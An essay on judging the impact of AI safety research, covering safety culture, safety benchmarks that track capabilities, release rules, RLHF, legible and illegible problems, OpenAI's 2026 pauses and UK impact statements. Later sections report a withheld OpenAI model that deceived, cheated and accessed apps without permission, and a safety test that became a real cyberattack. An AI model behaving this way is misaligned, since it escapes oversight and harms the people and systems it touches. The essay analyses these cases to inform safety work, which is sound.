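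Mackie's idea of a causal field helps explain why people overlook such factors. The question "What causes influenza?" has different answers depending on whether it is about people in general or only people already exposed to the virus. In the second case, the virus is part of the background. Likewise, if someone asks why Columbia broke up when other shuttles returned safely, the answer is the foam strike, because NASA's culture was much the same for all of them. The culture appears as a cause only when NASA is compared with organisations that behave differently. A funder who takes competition between AI companies for granted will similarly overlook it as a cause.

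Being an INUS condition is a low bar, however. A data centre's electricity supply is also an INUS condition of many AI catastrophes. What matters to a funder is how much the risk would fall if the factor disappeared and everything else stayed the same:

Reduction in risk = P(A and X and not Y)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer has a poor safety culture, a 4% chance of the other conditions that would turn it into a catastrophe, and a 5% chance of catastrophe by another route. If these are independent, fixing the culture lowers the risk by 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.95, or 1.9 percentage points. If the other conditions have only a 0.1% chance, fixing it lowers the risk by about 0.05 points, even though the culture is an INUS condition in both cases.

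Competition can also reduce the benefit. Another reader objected that a company that adopts a safety culture may lose ground to rivals that spend more on capabilities. If there is a 50% chance that a careless rival would cause the catastrophe anyway, the benefit falls from 1.9 points to about 1. Improving one company's culture may therefore be worth much less than improving a whole industry's.

### Evidence without repeated catastrophes

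Researchers learned how dangerous smoking is by comparing many smokers with many non-smokers, but they can't compare many worlds with good and bad AI safety cultures. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge this problem and look instead for factors that have reliably helped in similar settings.

The University of Bristol's *Minimising the Risks of Major Industrial Accidents* sorts the factors that recurred in the accidents it covers into ten themes, including leadership, operational culture, commercial pressure and oversight. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote Leveson's view that safety culture is the most important factor to fix. They also cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. If the same is true of AI, research that influences developers' habits now could matter more than a better technique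 that arrives later.

A list of factors found in accidents cannot show how much each factor raises the risk. To work that out, investigators would also have to know how common commercial pressure and poor communication are in organisations that have had no accident. Investigators also judge decisions already knowing that an accident followed. Leveson warns about this and cites the inquiry into the Clapham Junction rail crash in Britain, which concluded that hindsight can make almost any human decision look flawed. So the evidence about culture from accident investigations is much weaker than the evidence about smoking.

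It is also unclear how similar the settings are. A chemical plant doesn't try to deceive its operators, and its owners can usually learn from one explosion before the next. The reader who raised the problem of competition also pointed out that an advanced AI might be more intelligent than the people controlling it, and that humanity might not get a second try. These differences affect some factors more than others. Learning from past accidents helps less if the first serious one kills everyone. But a developer under pressure will probably leave out an expensive safety feature whether the hazard is a toxic gas or a deceptive model.

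Smaller failures happen repeatedly, which gives researchers some outcomes to compare. They could measure how often different developers' agents ignore instructions, and check whether companies that investigate near misses have fewer serious incidents later. This evidence would be useful, but a company could become very good at preventing common failures and still miss a rare one with different causes.

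Even when people know that a factor matters, they may not be able to change it for long. ISHN's *Report finds fatal flaws in NASA's safety culture* recounts that NASA changed after Challenger but eventually drifted back to its old ways. A workshop that makes AI engineers more careful this year might have no effect on a model they release ten years from now.

The largest gap is in the fourth premise. Accident research can support the claim that safety culture affects risk, but it cannot show that a particular machine learning paper improves safety culture. Hendrycks and Mazeika's x-risk sheet, a questionnaire about a paper's effects on existential risk, has separate questions for direct and diffuse effects. One sample answer includes a claimed benefit to safety culture from "field-building through creating a metric". Almost anyone who publishes a new benchmark could make the same claim.

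### How research drifts from its purpose

Hendrycks and Woodside defended research with only a loose connection to existential risk, but warned that it can stop serving its original aim. They thought this especially likely when the people doing the research care less about that aim, though even those who begin by caring may come to pursue substitute goals that no longer matter. They therefore wanted researchers and grantmakers motivated by existential risk to stay involved in a field and keep checking that its work was relevant.

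A direct impact story helps people notice when research drifts away from safety. If a team builds probes to catch sabotage by AI agents, a funder can ask each year how much sabotage the probes catch. But a team that aims to make machine learning researchers take safety more seriously might publish popular papers for years without anyone noticing that its work no longer concerns safety.

Drift can also turn into harm, because a researcher can raise a model's safety score by making the model more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety, and to show that it improves the balance between them. They gave the example of truthfulness, which can improve because a model becomes more honest or because it knows more, and knowing more also makes it more capable in general.

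### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Two years later, Hendrycks helped test this worry on a large scale in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these results that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.

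The team then ranked the same models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, with safer behaviour ranked higher. The correlation between two rankings is 100% if they are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. For comparison, the team cited a correlation of 81.5% between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. The team treated correlations below 40% as low.

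| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
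| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts designed to defeat safety training | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Willingness to depart from the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capabilities. A company could therefore improve its scores on them by training a larger model, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. But the last three rows show that more capable models were less safe in some ways, because they were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

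The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score adds two quantities:

Brier score = calibration error + average of a × (1 − a)

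where a is the model's accuracy at each level of confidence, and a lower total is better. Take one model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and another that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24. A researcher who compared them by Brier score would be rewarding accuracy.

These correlations come from a single point in time, so they show that safety and capability are entangled but not that research has drifted. Ren and colleagues describe some changes over time. Early researchers on robustness to corrupted images proposed metrics that controlled for general capability, and later researchers moved to metrics that controlled for it less well. People increasingly use the term "scalable oversight", which once meant supervising AI systems that surpass their human supervisors, for methods of improving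 mathematics performance. Ren and colleagues also describe how work can keep the safety label after its justification is gone, when people treat a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it, or when researchers reframe capabilities work to appeal to grantmakers. They report only a few cases and did not measure how common they are.

A high correlation between safety and capability scores does not prove that research on a safety benchmark is useless. The companies that build the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, so the two scores would rise together even if neither caused the other. A researcher could also hold the model fixed and test a method that makes it more truthful without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon norms like holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular. They also warn that a low correlation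 is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality.

Their more persuasive point is that a safety researcher probably adds less by working on a task that larger models will get better at anyway than by working on a problem that will persist or grow worse. A high correlation is therefore a good reason for a funder to ask what the project adds.

Later studies make it harder to defend a simple verdict on each benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of AI agents' behaviour are unsafe. Scores that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When the team counted only how often models recognised safe records, the correlation fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 as they tested more, so a correlation from a small group of models can be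 badly misleading. A program that always answered "unsafe" would also beat five of the 21 models on R-Judge's main score.

Safety benchmarks may not all measure the same quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that results for 134 models on eight safety benchmarks reflected three separate abilities. One was strictness in refusing requests, which was nearly independent of the ability behind TruthfulQA. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same safety label agreed with each other less than those with the same capability label. Safety may have several dimensions, so this disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad. But readers can't tell from a higher "safety score" alone which aspect of safety improved.

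All of these studies test models, so they can detect only one kind of drift, in which safety research turns into capabilities research. A project meant to improve safety culture could achieve nothing even if it has no effect on capabilities.

### The causal account that remains

Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that people still need to understand the causal links between research and its impact, even when those links are indirect or diffuse. They argued for a diverse portfolio of research but not for funding everything, and they thought some ideas popular in academia and industry might do nothing to reduce existential risk, however their supporters presented them.

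Their argument rules out requiring every project to trace a short chain of causes to a particular catastrophe. A funder who followed that rule in the 1990s would have paid for better foam or better seals but not for a study of how NASA handled bad news. The argument doesn't rule out the more modest requirement of a short account of impact, because a researcher can give one by naming a contributing factor. The account must also explain why changing that factor would lower the risk, which accident research can help with, and how the project would change it, which the researcher has to work out.

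Research impact is much easier to judge for some factors than for others. A researcher who wants to make monitoring cheaper can measure what a monitor costs to run before and after the project, and ask developers whether cost is the reason they don't use one. If they say monitors slow their products too much, the project should probably aim at speed instead. A researcher who hopes a new benchmark will improve safety culture has a harder task, but could still name the engineers whose behavior it should change and say what a funder should expect to see them doing a year later.

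## Research whose effect depends on what others do with it

In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that no technical advance in AI safety helps by itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and how they use it. Suppose a developer monitors 500 of its 1,000 AI agents, and a researcher then halves the cost of monitoring. For the same money, the developer could monitor all 1,000, or it could run 2,000 agents and monitor half, leaving 1,000 unmonitored instead of 500. So the truth of a short, technical impact story like "cheaper monitoring makes AI agents safer" depends on the developer's plans.

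Critch gave similar examples. An AI system that reliably does what its user intends can help that user write code for a more dangerous system. Interpretability tools show developers what they are building, which helps them build it faster. A truthful model gives truthful answers to somebody with reckless plans. Companies immediately use almost any technique for making AI do what people want in their products and internal tools, so Critch thought that safety advances nearly always bring powerful AI closer.

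Critch did not conclude that such advances are bad, because slower progress could let unused computing power pile up, making AI improve more suddenly when somebody finally used it. Critch was also glad that OpenAI had released GPT-4 quickly, because the release helped the public come to terms with what AI could do. So neither calling a project safety research nor showing that it speeds up AI settles whether it helps. Critch offered no general rule, but advised thinking through how people will actually use the result.

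One reader replied that a researcher can work on obedience without studying companies and governments, provided that AI with badly specified goals is much more dangerous than AI that obeys the wrong people. This is a fair argument that not every researcher needs to study politics. But somebody still has to compare the two dangers, which includes judging how people will use obedient AI.

Another reader thought some technical work was almost always good, such as public demonstrations of how easily people can strip the safety training from a model. A third reader pointed out that the benefit came from publishing the results. If only one careless company had them, it could use them as instructions for removing safeguards.

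### Two rules for releasing a system

Critch (2020) had made a narrower version of the argument four years earlier in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which scored ten areas of AI research by how much they would help to prevent an existential catastrophe. Interpretability and accountability each got 8 out of 10. Robustness, the study of how to keep AI systems working in conditions unlike those they were trained in, got 1.

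The usual argument for robustness research is that better methods should prevent disasters, because a powerful system that behaves well only in familiar conditions could fail disastrously in new ones. But companies need robust systems before they can sell them, so Critch expected the industry to pay for this research anyway, and thought that progress would "mostly be used to help roll out more AI technologies" sooner.

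Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy, replied that this seemed to assume companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level. He thought it more plausible that they weigh several qualities together. For example, they might release a system once the sum of its reliability and speed reaches a certain level.

The choice of rule changes what the research achieves. Suppose a system scores 60 points for reliability and 30 for speed, and each score rises by 10 points a year. A researcher then finds a method that immediately adds 10 points to reliability.

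If the company releases the system once its reliability reaches 90, the method shortens the wait from three years to two, and the released system is exactly as reliable as it would have been without the method. If the company instead releases once reliability and speed add up to 150, the method shortens the wait from three years to two and a half, and the released system has a reliability of 95 instead of 90 and a speed of 55 instead of 60.

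More generally, suppose reliability rises by *a* points a year and speed by *b*, and the method adds *d* points of reliability. The total starts *d* points higher and grows by *a* + *b* a year, so the release comes d/(a + b) years sooner. The system misses that much ordinary progress in reliability, which leaves a gain of

d − a × d/(a + b) = d × b/(a + b)

In the example, half of the 10 points survive to the release.

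Critch more or less accepted Christiano's description of the assumption, and thought reliability mattered so much more than anything else in real decisions that treating it as the only factor was roughly right. The two rules are therefore ends of a scale, and the dispute is about how much weight companies give to reliability. If a point of reliability counts nine times as much as a point of speed, the result in the example is very close to Critch's prediction. A company could also release on a fixed date, perhaps to match a rival, and then the whole improvement would reach the public.

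| When the company releases the system | Wait with the new method | Reliability at release |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 90 | 2 years | 90 |
| Nine times reliability, plus speed, reaches 870 | 2.1 years | 91 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 150 | 2.5 years | 95 |
| A fixed date three years away | 3 years | 100 |

Without the method, every row would show three years and 90 points. Whether the third row is an improvement depends on what people would have done with the lost six months. If they would have found and fixed other dangers, five more points of reliability may not make up for the lost time.

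Christiano also thought that Critch's concerns made robustness more important. Critch had imagined AI systems performing a risky operation a million times. To be even 55% sure that none of these operations ends in disaster, people would need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one. They would also need to know whether an operation that was safe the first thousand times would stay safe as the world changed, and Christiano pointed out that answering this is basically the goal of robustness research. Critch had given the field some credit for this, but for its educational value to researchers (4 out of 10), not as a direct contribution.

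Critch thought technical research could do most good by showing that a rule is feasible before anyone demands it. If the technique needed to comply with a safety law is ten years away, companies can say that compliance is impossible. That is harder to argue if researchers have already published the technique. In the example above, a regulator might respond to the new method by raising the required reliability from 90 to 100. The company would then release after three years, as it would have without the method, but the system would be ten points more reliable. The same result can therefore lead to an earlier release or a safer one, depending on whether anyone raises the standard.

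### How to find out which rule companies follow

If companies release at a fixed level of reliability, a better method should shorten the time between releases and leave the failure rate at release unchanged. If they weigh reliability against other qualities, the failure rate should fall as well. Researchers could choose a method that companies adopted on a known date and compare the models released before and after that date. They would have to test all the models on the same tasks, because customers give newer models harder work, and a more reliable model can fail just as often on harder tasks.

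A company's other decisions also help show how it treats reliability. A company that sells a fast, error-prone model alongside a slower, more reliable one is evidently willing to trade reliability for speed, while one that withholds an unreliable model that is better in every other way probably has a minimum standard. Many companies may set a minimum for a few alarming failures and accept trade-offs on everything else, in which case a funder needs to know which failures the minimum covers.

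Both rules also treat reliability as a single number that the company can measure. A method might improve the score on the company's tests without affecting the failures those tests miss. If the company uses the score to set the release date, the system comes out a year early, with one less year of work on those failures. Critics of the field's most widely used technique think something like this happened with it.

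### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. People compare or rate a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those judgments, and the developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. By 2023, GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat had all been trained with some form of RLHF. The simple argument for its impact is that a model trained on what people approve of is more likely to do what people want.

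Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in 2023. Christiano never expected RLHF to be enough, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action, and a model could behave well until it was able to do serious harm. But proposed remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same training methods. Before 2017, most researchers Christiano talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in how such training might go wrong. A working version of RLHF would let researchers study those failures instead of speculating about them.

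Critics' two main objections were that RLHF made models more useful and therefore more profitable, which hastened the development of more dangerous ones, and that it taught models to avoid behaviour that looked bad without removing bad behaviour that looked fine.

Christiano argued that RLHF did little to hasten AI, because companies would have developed it anyway once they needed it, and training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Holding it back might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change. Christiano guessed that their own work in those years had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. In response to the charge that RLHF hides problems, Christiano argued that developers without it would have covered up the same superficial faults with cruder methods, and that researchers could still train models without it when they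 wanted to see the faults.

One critic thought ChatGPT, released shortly before, refuted this defence. The critic argued that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI development as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Microsoft and Google. Christiano thought people were mainly responding to a convenient chatbot that anyone could try, and that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

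They disagreed less once they compared figures. The critic estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that, and estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer. The critic estimated eight to 16 weeks.

To make up for this, RLHF would have to make the remaining safety research about 1% to 3% more productive, if ten years of research remained when ChatGPT came out, all weeks were equally valuable, and the whole effect of ChatGPT were due to RLHF. Four weeks is 0.8% of ten years, and 16 weeks is 3.1%. Christiano would set a lower target, having expected most of the useful research to happen when researchers could study nearly dangerous systems, so that a week lost earlier would matter less.

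The critic soon saw Microsoft's new chatbot, Sydney, as a possible test of whether companies could have managed without RLHF. Sydney behaved so badly towards users that the critic considered it commercially unviable, and one commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since it repeated itself more than some earlier models that also lacked RLHF. Sydney can't show whether companies needed RLHF, because it is only one product and outsiders had to guess how Microsoft trained it.

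Another commenter guessed that RLHF improved a model's good answers only modestly but did much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies base release decisions largely on the bad ones. If so, RLHF improved the kind of reliability that Critch thought would lead to earlier releases, which connects this dispute to the one about robustness.

The argument against RLHF that Christiano found most compelling was about timing. RLHF worked surprisingly well, but Christiano had expected the techniques meant to follow it, such as debate, to start working on fairly small language models. They needed models about a hundred times larger, which delayed the next step by years. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else while they waited for companies to develop RLHF for their own reasons.

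Later evidence has not shown either side to be right. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* describes RLHF as a technique with new capabilities and many old problems, and calls for companies to disclose more about how they use it so that outsiders can hold them to account. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people asked of it.

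Nine years after OpenAI began working on RLHF, it still could not reliably train deception out of its models. That is disappointing for anyone who hoped RLHF would soon lead to solutions for the harder problems. But OpenAI's testers did notice the deception, so it was not hidden in the way critics had feared, although nobody knows what the testers missed. Human feedback may not have caused the deception, because developers also use reinforcement learning to reward models for completing tasks. Nobody can observe how quickly AI would have advanced without RLHF.

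### Problems that leaders can and cannot see

Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that solving well-understood problems leaves less time for obscure ones. The argument partly generalises the dispute over RLHF. Dai had often said that more philosophers should work on AI safety, but was unhappy to hear that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, and developed the argument while trying to work out why.

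Suppose leaders understand one problem but not another, and will release a powerful system as soon as researchers solve the one they understand, which should take four years. Each year there is a 10% chance that somebody solves the other problem, so the chance of solving it before the release is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If a breakthrough solves the first problem a year early, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

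Now suppose somebody explains the obscure problem well enough that leaders might wait until both problems are solved. Even a 30% chance that they wait raises the chance of solving the obscure problem in time from 34% to 54%. Dai ranked this kind of explanation above trying to solve an obscure problem directly, because developers are unlikely to use a solution to a problem they can't see.

The argument implies that a team does something valuable by making its own obscure problem visible, but may do harm if it then solves that problem while other problems remain obscure. Dai thought such a team should change direction once the problem is visible, although its staff and funders will probably want to continue.

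Dai's examples of visible problems were models that help terrorists build biological weapons or say they want to exterminate humanity. At first Dai gave no examples of obscure problems, expecting most readers to misunderstand or dismiss them. After many requests, Dai listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One is that AI could give people so much power that it corrupts their values. Another is that human morality often comes from competition for status, with frightening results, so an AI that faithfully adopted it might be dangerous.

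Some readers distrusted the form of the argument, and one was suspicious of any claim that people should avoid a plainly good improvement because others will react badly to it. Dai replied that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a more capable system does harm only if somebody releases it too soon or fails to secure it. The reader thought the two cases differed in degree, because capabilities research directly builds the dangerous system. That seems right, so Dai's argument needs better evidence about how leaders will react.

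#### Do leaders stop?

Many readers doubted that leaders would wait for a visible problem to be solved. One expected competition to push a company into releasing a system even after someone had demonstrated a 20% chance of catastrophe. Another thought leaders already understood the danger but would lose too much by waiting, so they needed a solution that required less sacrifice rather than a clearer explanation.

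Dai replied that a critic could replace "visible problems" with "problems that are actually likely to stop a release", and the conclusion would still hold for those. This keeps the argument valid but narrows its conclusion. If only a few problems can stop a release, Dai's warning applies only to research on those few.

Carlsmith's new job may be a counterexample. One reader expected the job to include work on Anthropic's model spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. The reader thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because the spec was mediocre. If so, improving the spec would make the model safer without bringing its release forward, as in the fixed-date row of the table.

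If leaders never wait, Dai's warning about visible problems does not hold, but explaining obscure problems could still be worthwhile. In the example, if an explanation attracted enough researchers to double the annual chance of a solution to 20%, the chance of solving the problem within four years would rise to 59%.

#### Visible to whom, and when?

Dai admitted that visibility is a matter of degree but treated it as all or nothing for simplicity, which affects the advice. A reader pointed out that trying to solve a partly understood problem is often a good way to help people understand it. Researchers can also make faster progress once a problem is visible, because they can produce it in an experiment and test solutions. Christiano defended RLHF on similar grounds, arguing that people may have to solve a visible problem before they can work on an obscure one. Dai responded by asking whether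 there were even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

Another reader thought that many researchers already followed Dai's principle and disagreed only about which problems were obscure. Someone who studies how to monitor AI agents may believe that executives don't yet appreciate the danger but will once agents become more capable. If so, preparing a solution makes more sense than spending years on persuasion. Dai is more pessimistic about philosophical problems, which leaders might not notice in time.

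Dai still thought it useful to state the principle, and used MIRI's campaign to halt frontier AI development as an example. MIRI focuses on the danger that misaligned AI will take over. If someone found a convincing way to align AI, the public would have no reason left to support a halt, even if all the other problems remained.

#### Are obscure problems important?

The reader who suspected that obscure problems tend to be unimportant asked for an example of a problem that had once seemed like navel-gazing but now obviously mattered. Dai pointed to a list of philosophical problems and to a philosopher who considered them important but saw little interest in them among AI researchers. The reader replied that people could solve most of these problems after building advanced AI, as long as the AI accepted correction.

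Dai later wrote that some of the listed problems had become more widely understood. But one philosopher's agreement and AI researchers' lack of interest show only that a problem is neglected, and you would expect unimportant problems to be neglected too. A funder would still need a separate argument that each problem is important.

Dai also suggested persuading leaders that there are probably serious problems they can't see, which would avoid the need to explain each one. But a leader who accepted this would have no way to tell when it was safe to proceed. A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* said that alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition about visible problems, except when the people doing it can explain why theirs isn't. That exception would itself require researchers to give a short account of their impact.

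### What OpenAI did in 2026

When readers debated Dai's argument in late 2025, one complained that OpenAI and xAI seemed to release new models regardless of most safety concerns. Better evidence emerged in 2026, at least about OpenAI.

In July 2026, a safety test of OpenAI's models turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and was slowing work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited both developments as signs of growing risk.

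OpenAI had by then paused reinforcement learning for its newest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources towards safety.

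On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards, and two more models soon followed.

OpenAI then decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The company had reportedly expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

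These events are good evidence that leaders sometimes stop for a visible problem. The delays were also costly. Liu reports that investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth compared with Anthropic's, and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

But the delays were short. OpenAI slowed Astra, then announced its release with new safeguards less than a month later, and the model still had its hacking abilities. The safeguards probably made the release both earlier and safer than it would have been without them. An outsider can't tell which effect was larger without knowing whether OpenAI would have kept waiting if the safeguards had not worked.

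GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it might have. OpenAI withheld a more capable model because of its behaviour, which looks like the kind of minimum standard Critch had in mind. But the company's explanation was closer to Christiano's rule. It said that the model had become more persistent and that it needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

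Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's reasons. Liu quotes people who suspected that a pause for safety could become a convenient explanation for a disappointing training run. And OpenAI was under outside pressure. In June, the US government had asked it to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, with customer-by-customer approval (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). Former researchers had issued public warnings, and some employees had resigned (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company under less scrutiny, or a rival further behind, might not have stopped.

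OpenAI has argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants developers to adopt common rules. If they did, more of the visible problems would delay releases, and Dai's warning would apply to more research.

The evidence is less informative about obscure problems. OpenAI's stated reasons for delay were hacking, deception and unauthorised actions, none of which resembles the philosophical problems on Dai's list. Dai would expect this, but so would someone who thinks those problems are unimportant or can wait.

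A simpler reason for funders to be cautious about visible problems is that once a problem holds up a release, the company has a strong incentive to pay for a solution itself, as OpenAI did when it moved resources to safety. An outside grant for the same work may therefore add little, whether or not it speeds up the release.

A funder could still support such work after finding out how the company would use it. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A cheaper monitor would therefore do little to increase the number of these uses that OpenAI monitors. OpenAI could spend the savings on more thorough checks or use the freed computing power to train its next model, and the researcher should ask which.

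## What happens when impact statements are compulsory

From 2009 until March 2020, Britain's research councils, which distribute public money for research, used a form called Pathways to Impact to ask grant applicants how other people would use their research.

The form had two parts, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. In a summary of up to 4,000 characters, applicants described who outside academia would benefit from the research and how. In a two-page attachment, they explained how they would bring about those benefits. An engineer might name hospitals in the summary and plan a workshop for hospital managers in the attachment.

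The councils told applicants who could see no pathway to impact to use the space to explain why, so nobody had to invent a benefit. RCUK, the councils' umbrella body, told reviewers not to penalise such an application if they accepted the explanation, and suggested that they could grade its impact as adequate. But reviewers were also supposed to credit particularly strong or innovative plans. An applicant who honestly admitted seeing no pathway could therefore be graded below one who told a good story, which is a real disadvantage when money is short.

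### What academics said about their statements

*Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017) drew on the reflections of 50 academics in Britain and Australia, which had a similar requirement. Many described exaggerating. One British professor, quoted in *Impact sensationalism* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016), said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." An Australian professor thought that anyone too ethical to bend the rules would get into trouble with their university. The tension was greatest in theoretical subjects. Others saw less of a problem, and an Australian lecturer thought it imaginative rather than dishonest to describe how a project might fit into a bigger picture.

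People rarely admit to misleading their funders if they didn't, so these interviews are good evidence that some academics exaggerated and felt pushed into it. The interviews don't show how many did so or how far their statements were from the truth. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, replied that only a small number of proposals went too far, and that expert reviewers could tell plausible claims from fictitious ones. But Byrne had an interest in defending the system, and "a small number" is too vague to establish how common exaggeration was.

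Some academics who had assessed grants told Chubb and Watermeyer that they did not treat impact as a deciding factor, while others said they did. The councils insisted that the quality of the research came first, but applicants who don't know which kind of reviewer they will get have good reason to assume that the statement counts.

Reviewers' preferences can also influence what applicants claim. In *How to evaluate ex ante impact of funding proposals?*, Ma, Luo and colleagues studied reviewers' comments on applications to Science Foundation Ireland. The reviewers favoured short-term, tangible impacts, especially commercial ones. Some said they could not judge long-term impact because it depended on what the research found. An applicant whose work might matter in 25 years therefore has a reason to write about a spin-off company instead.

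*Think of Impact Statements As Maps, Not Short Stories* (Ma, 2020) suggests that funders of exploratory research should judge applicants' planned activities and existing partnerships rather than the impact they predict. Reviewers could at least check whether a partnership exists. But applicants may fill the page with podcasts and seminars. Duncan Green, of Oxfam and the London School of Economics, complains that many academics already mistake frenetic activity for impact. He wants them to have a more explicit theory of change that identifies who controls the decision they hope to influence, what those people listen to, and whether change is likely to come gradually or in a crisis.

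### Why Britain dropped the form

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which now oversees the research councils, decided in December 2019 to abolish the form, as Research Professional News reported in *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact and Summary Impact statement*. The memo's main reason, reproduced in Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela's *Coherence Front to Back Key to Usable Impact Statements* (2020), was UKRI's belief that although the form had helped to change research culture, in most cases the information in it did not lead to better funding decisions.

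Officials gave other reasons in public. EPSRC (2020), the council for engineering and the physical sciences, told its reviewers that the change would reduce bureaucracy and end a "one size fits all" approach. The UK government's *Simplified processes provide welcome boost for UK researchers* (2020) described trials of new application processes that would not require researchers to "precisely forecast" the long-term benefits of unpredictable work. A Research Professional News columnist objected in *The Government wants to make applications easier* that this misrepresented the old policy. The columnist was mostly right, because the attachment was a plan of action, but the summary of who would benefit was closer to a forecast.

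If the memo was correct, it is a strong argument against using impact statements to choose between applicants, but a weaker one against having researchers write them, since UKRI also credited the form with a change in culture. Writing a plan still did not guarantee that anyone would carry it out. The University of Oxford mentions a report from the council that funds astronomy and particle physics on why the statements were not leading to the expected activities. The proposed remedy was clearer guidance on what a good statement contained.

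Impact then stopped being a separate criterion at EPSRC, and reviewers considered it as part of a project's quality. In Times Higher Education's *Removing pathways to impact could see research lose its way*, an opponent of the change predicted that funders would go back to judging applications on academic excellence and their own strategic priorities. Two years later, UKRI consulted researchers about the role of impact, according to Research Professional News' *Consultation follows controversial move to scrap Pathways to Impact requirement* (2022). Applicants must still consider who could benefit, but within the main case for the research. The weight given to impact varies from call to call, according to the University of Essex's *Impact in Funding Applications*.

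Other funders still want a separate account of impact. Toomey, Marder and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the language of research impact* that the Dutch Research Council requires an impact plan based on a logic model, a chart of how a project's activities lead to its results. They object that such plans suit programmes, not research. A city that plants trees has a goal and can count the trees that survive, but an ecologist who studies them starts with a question and can't know in advance what the answer will imply.

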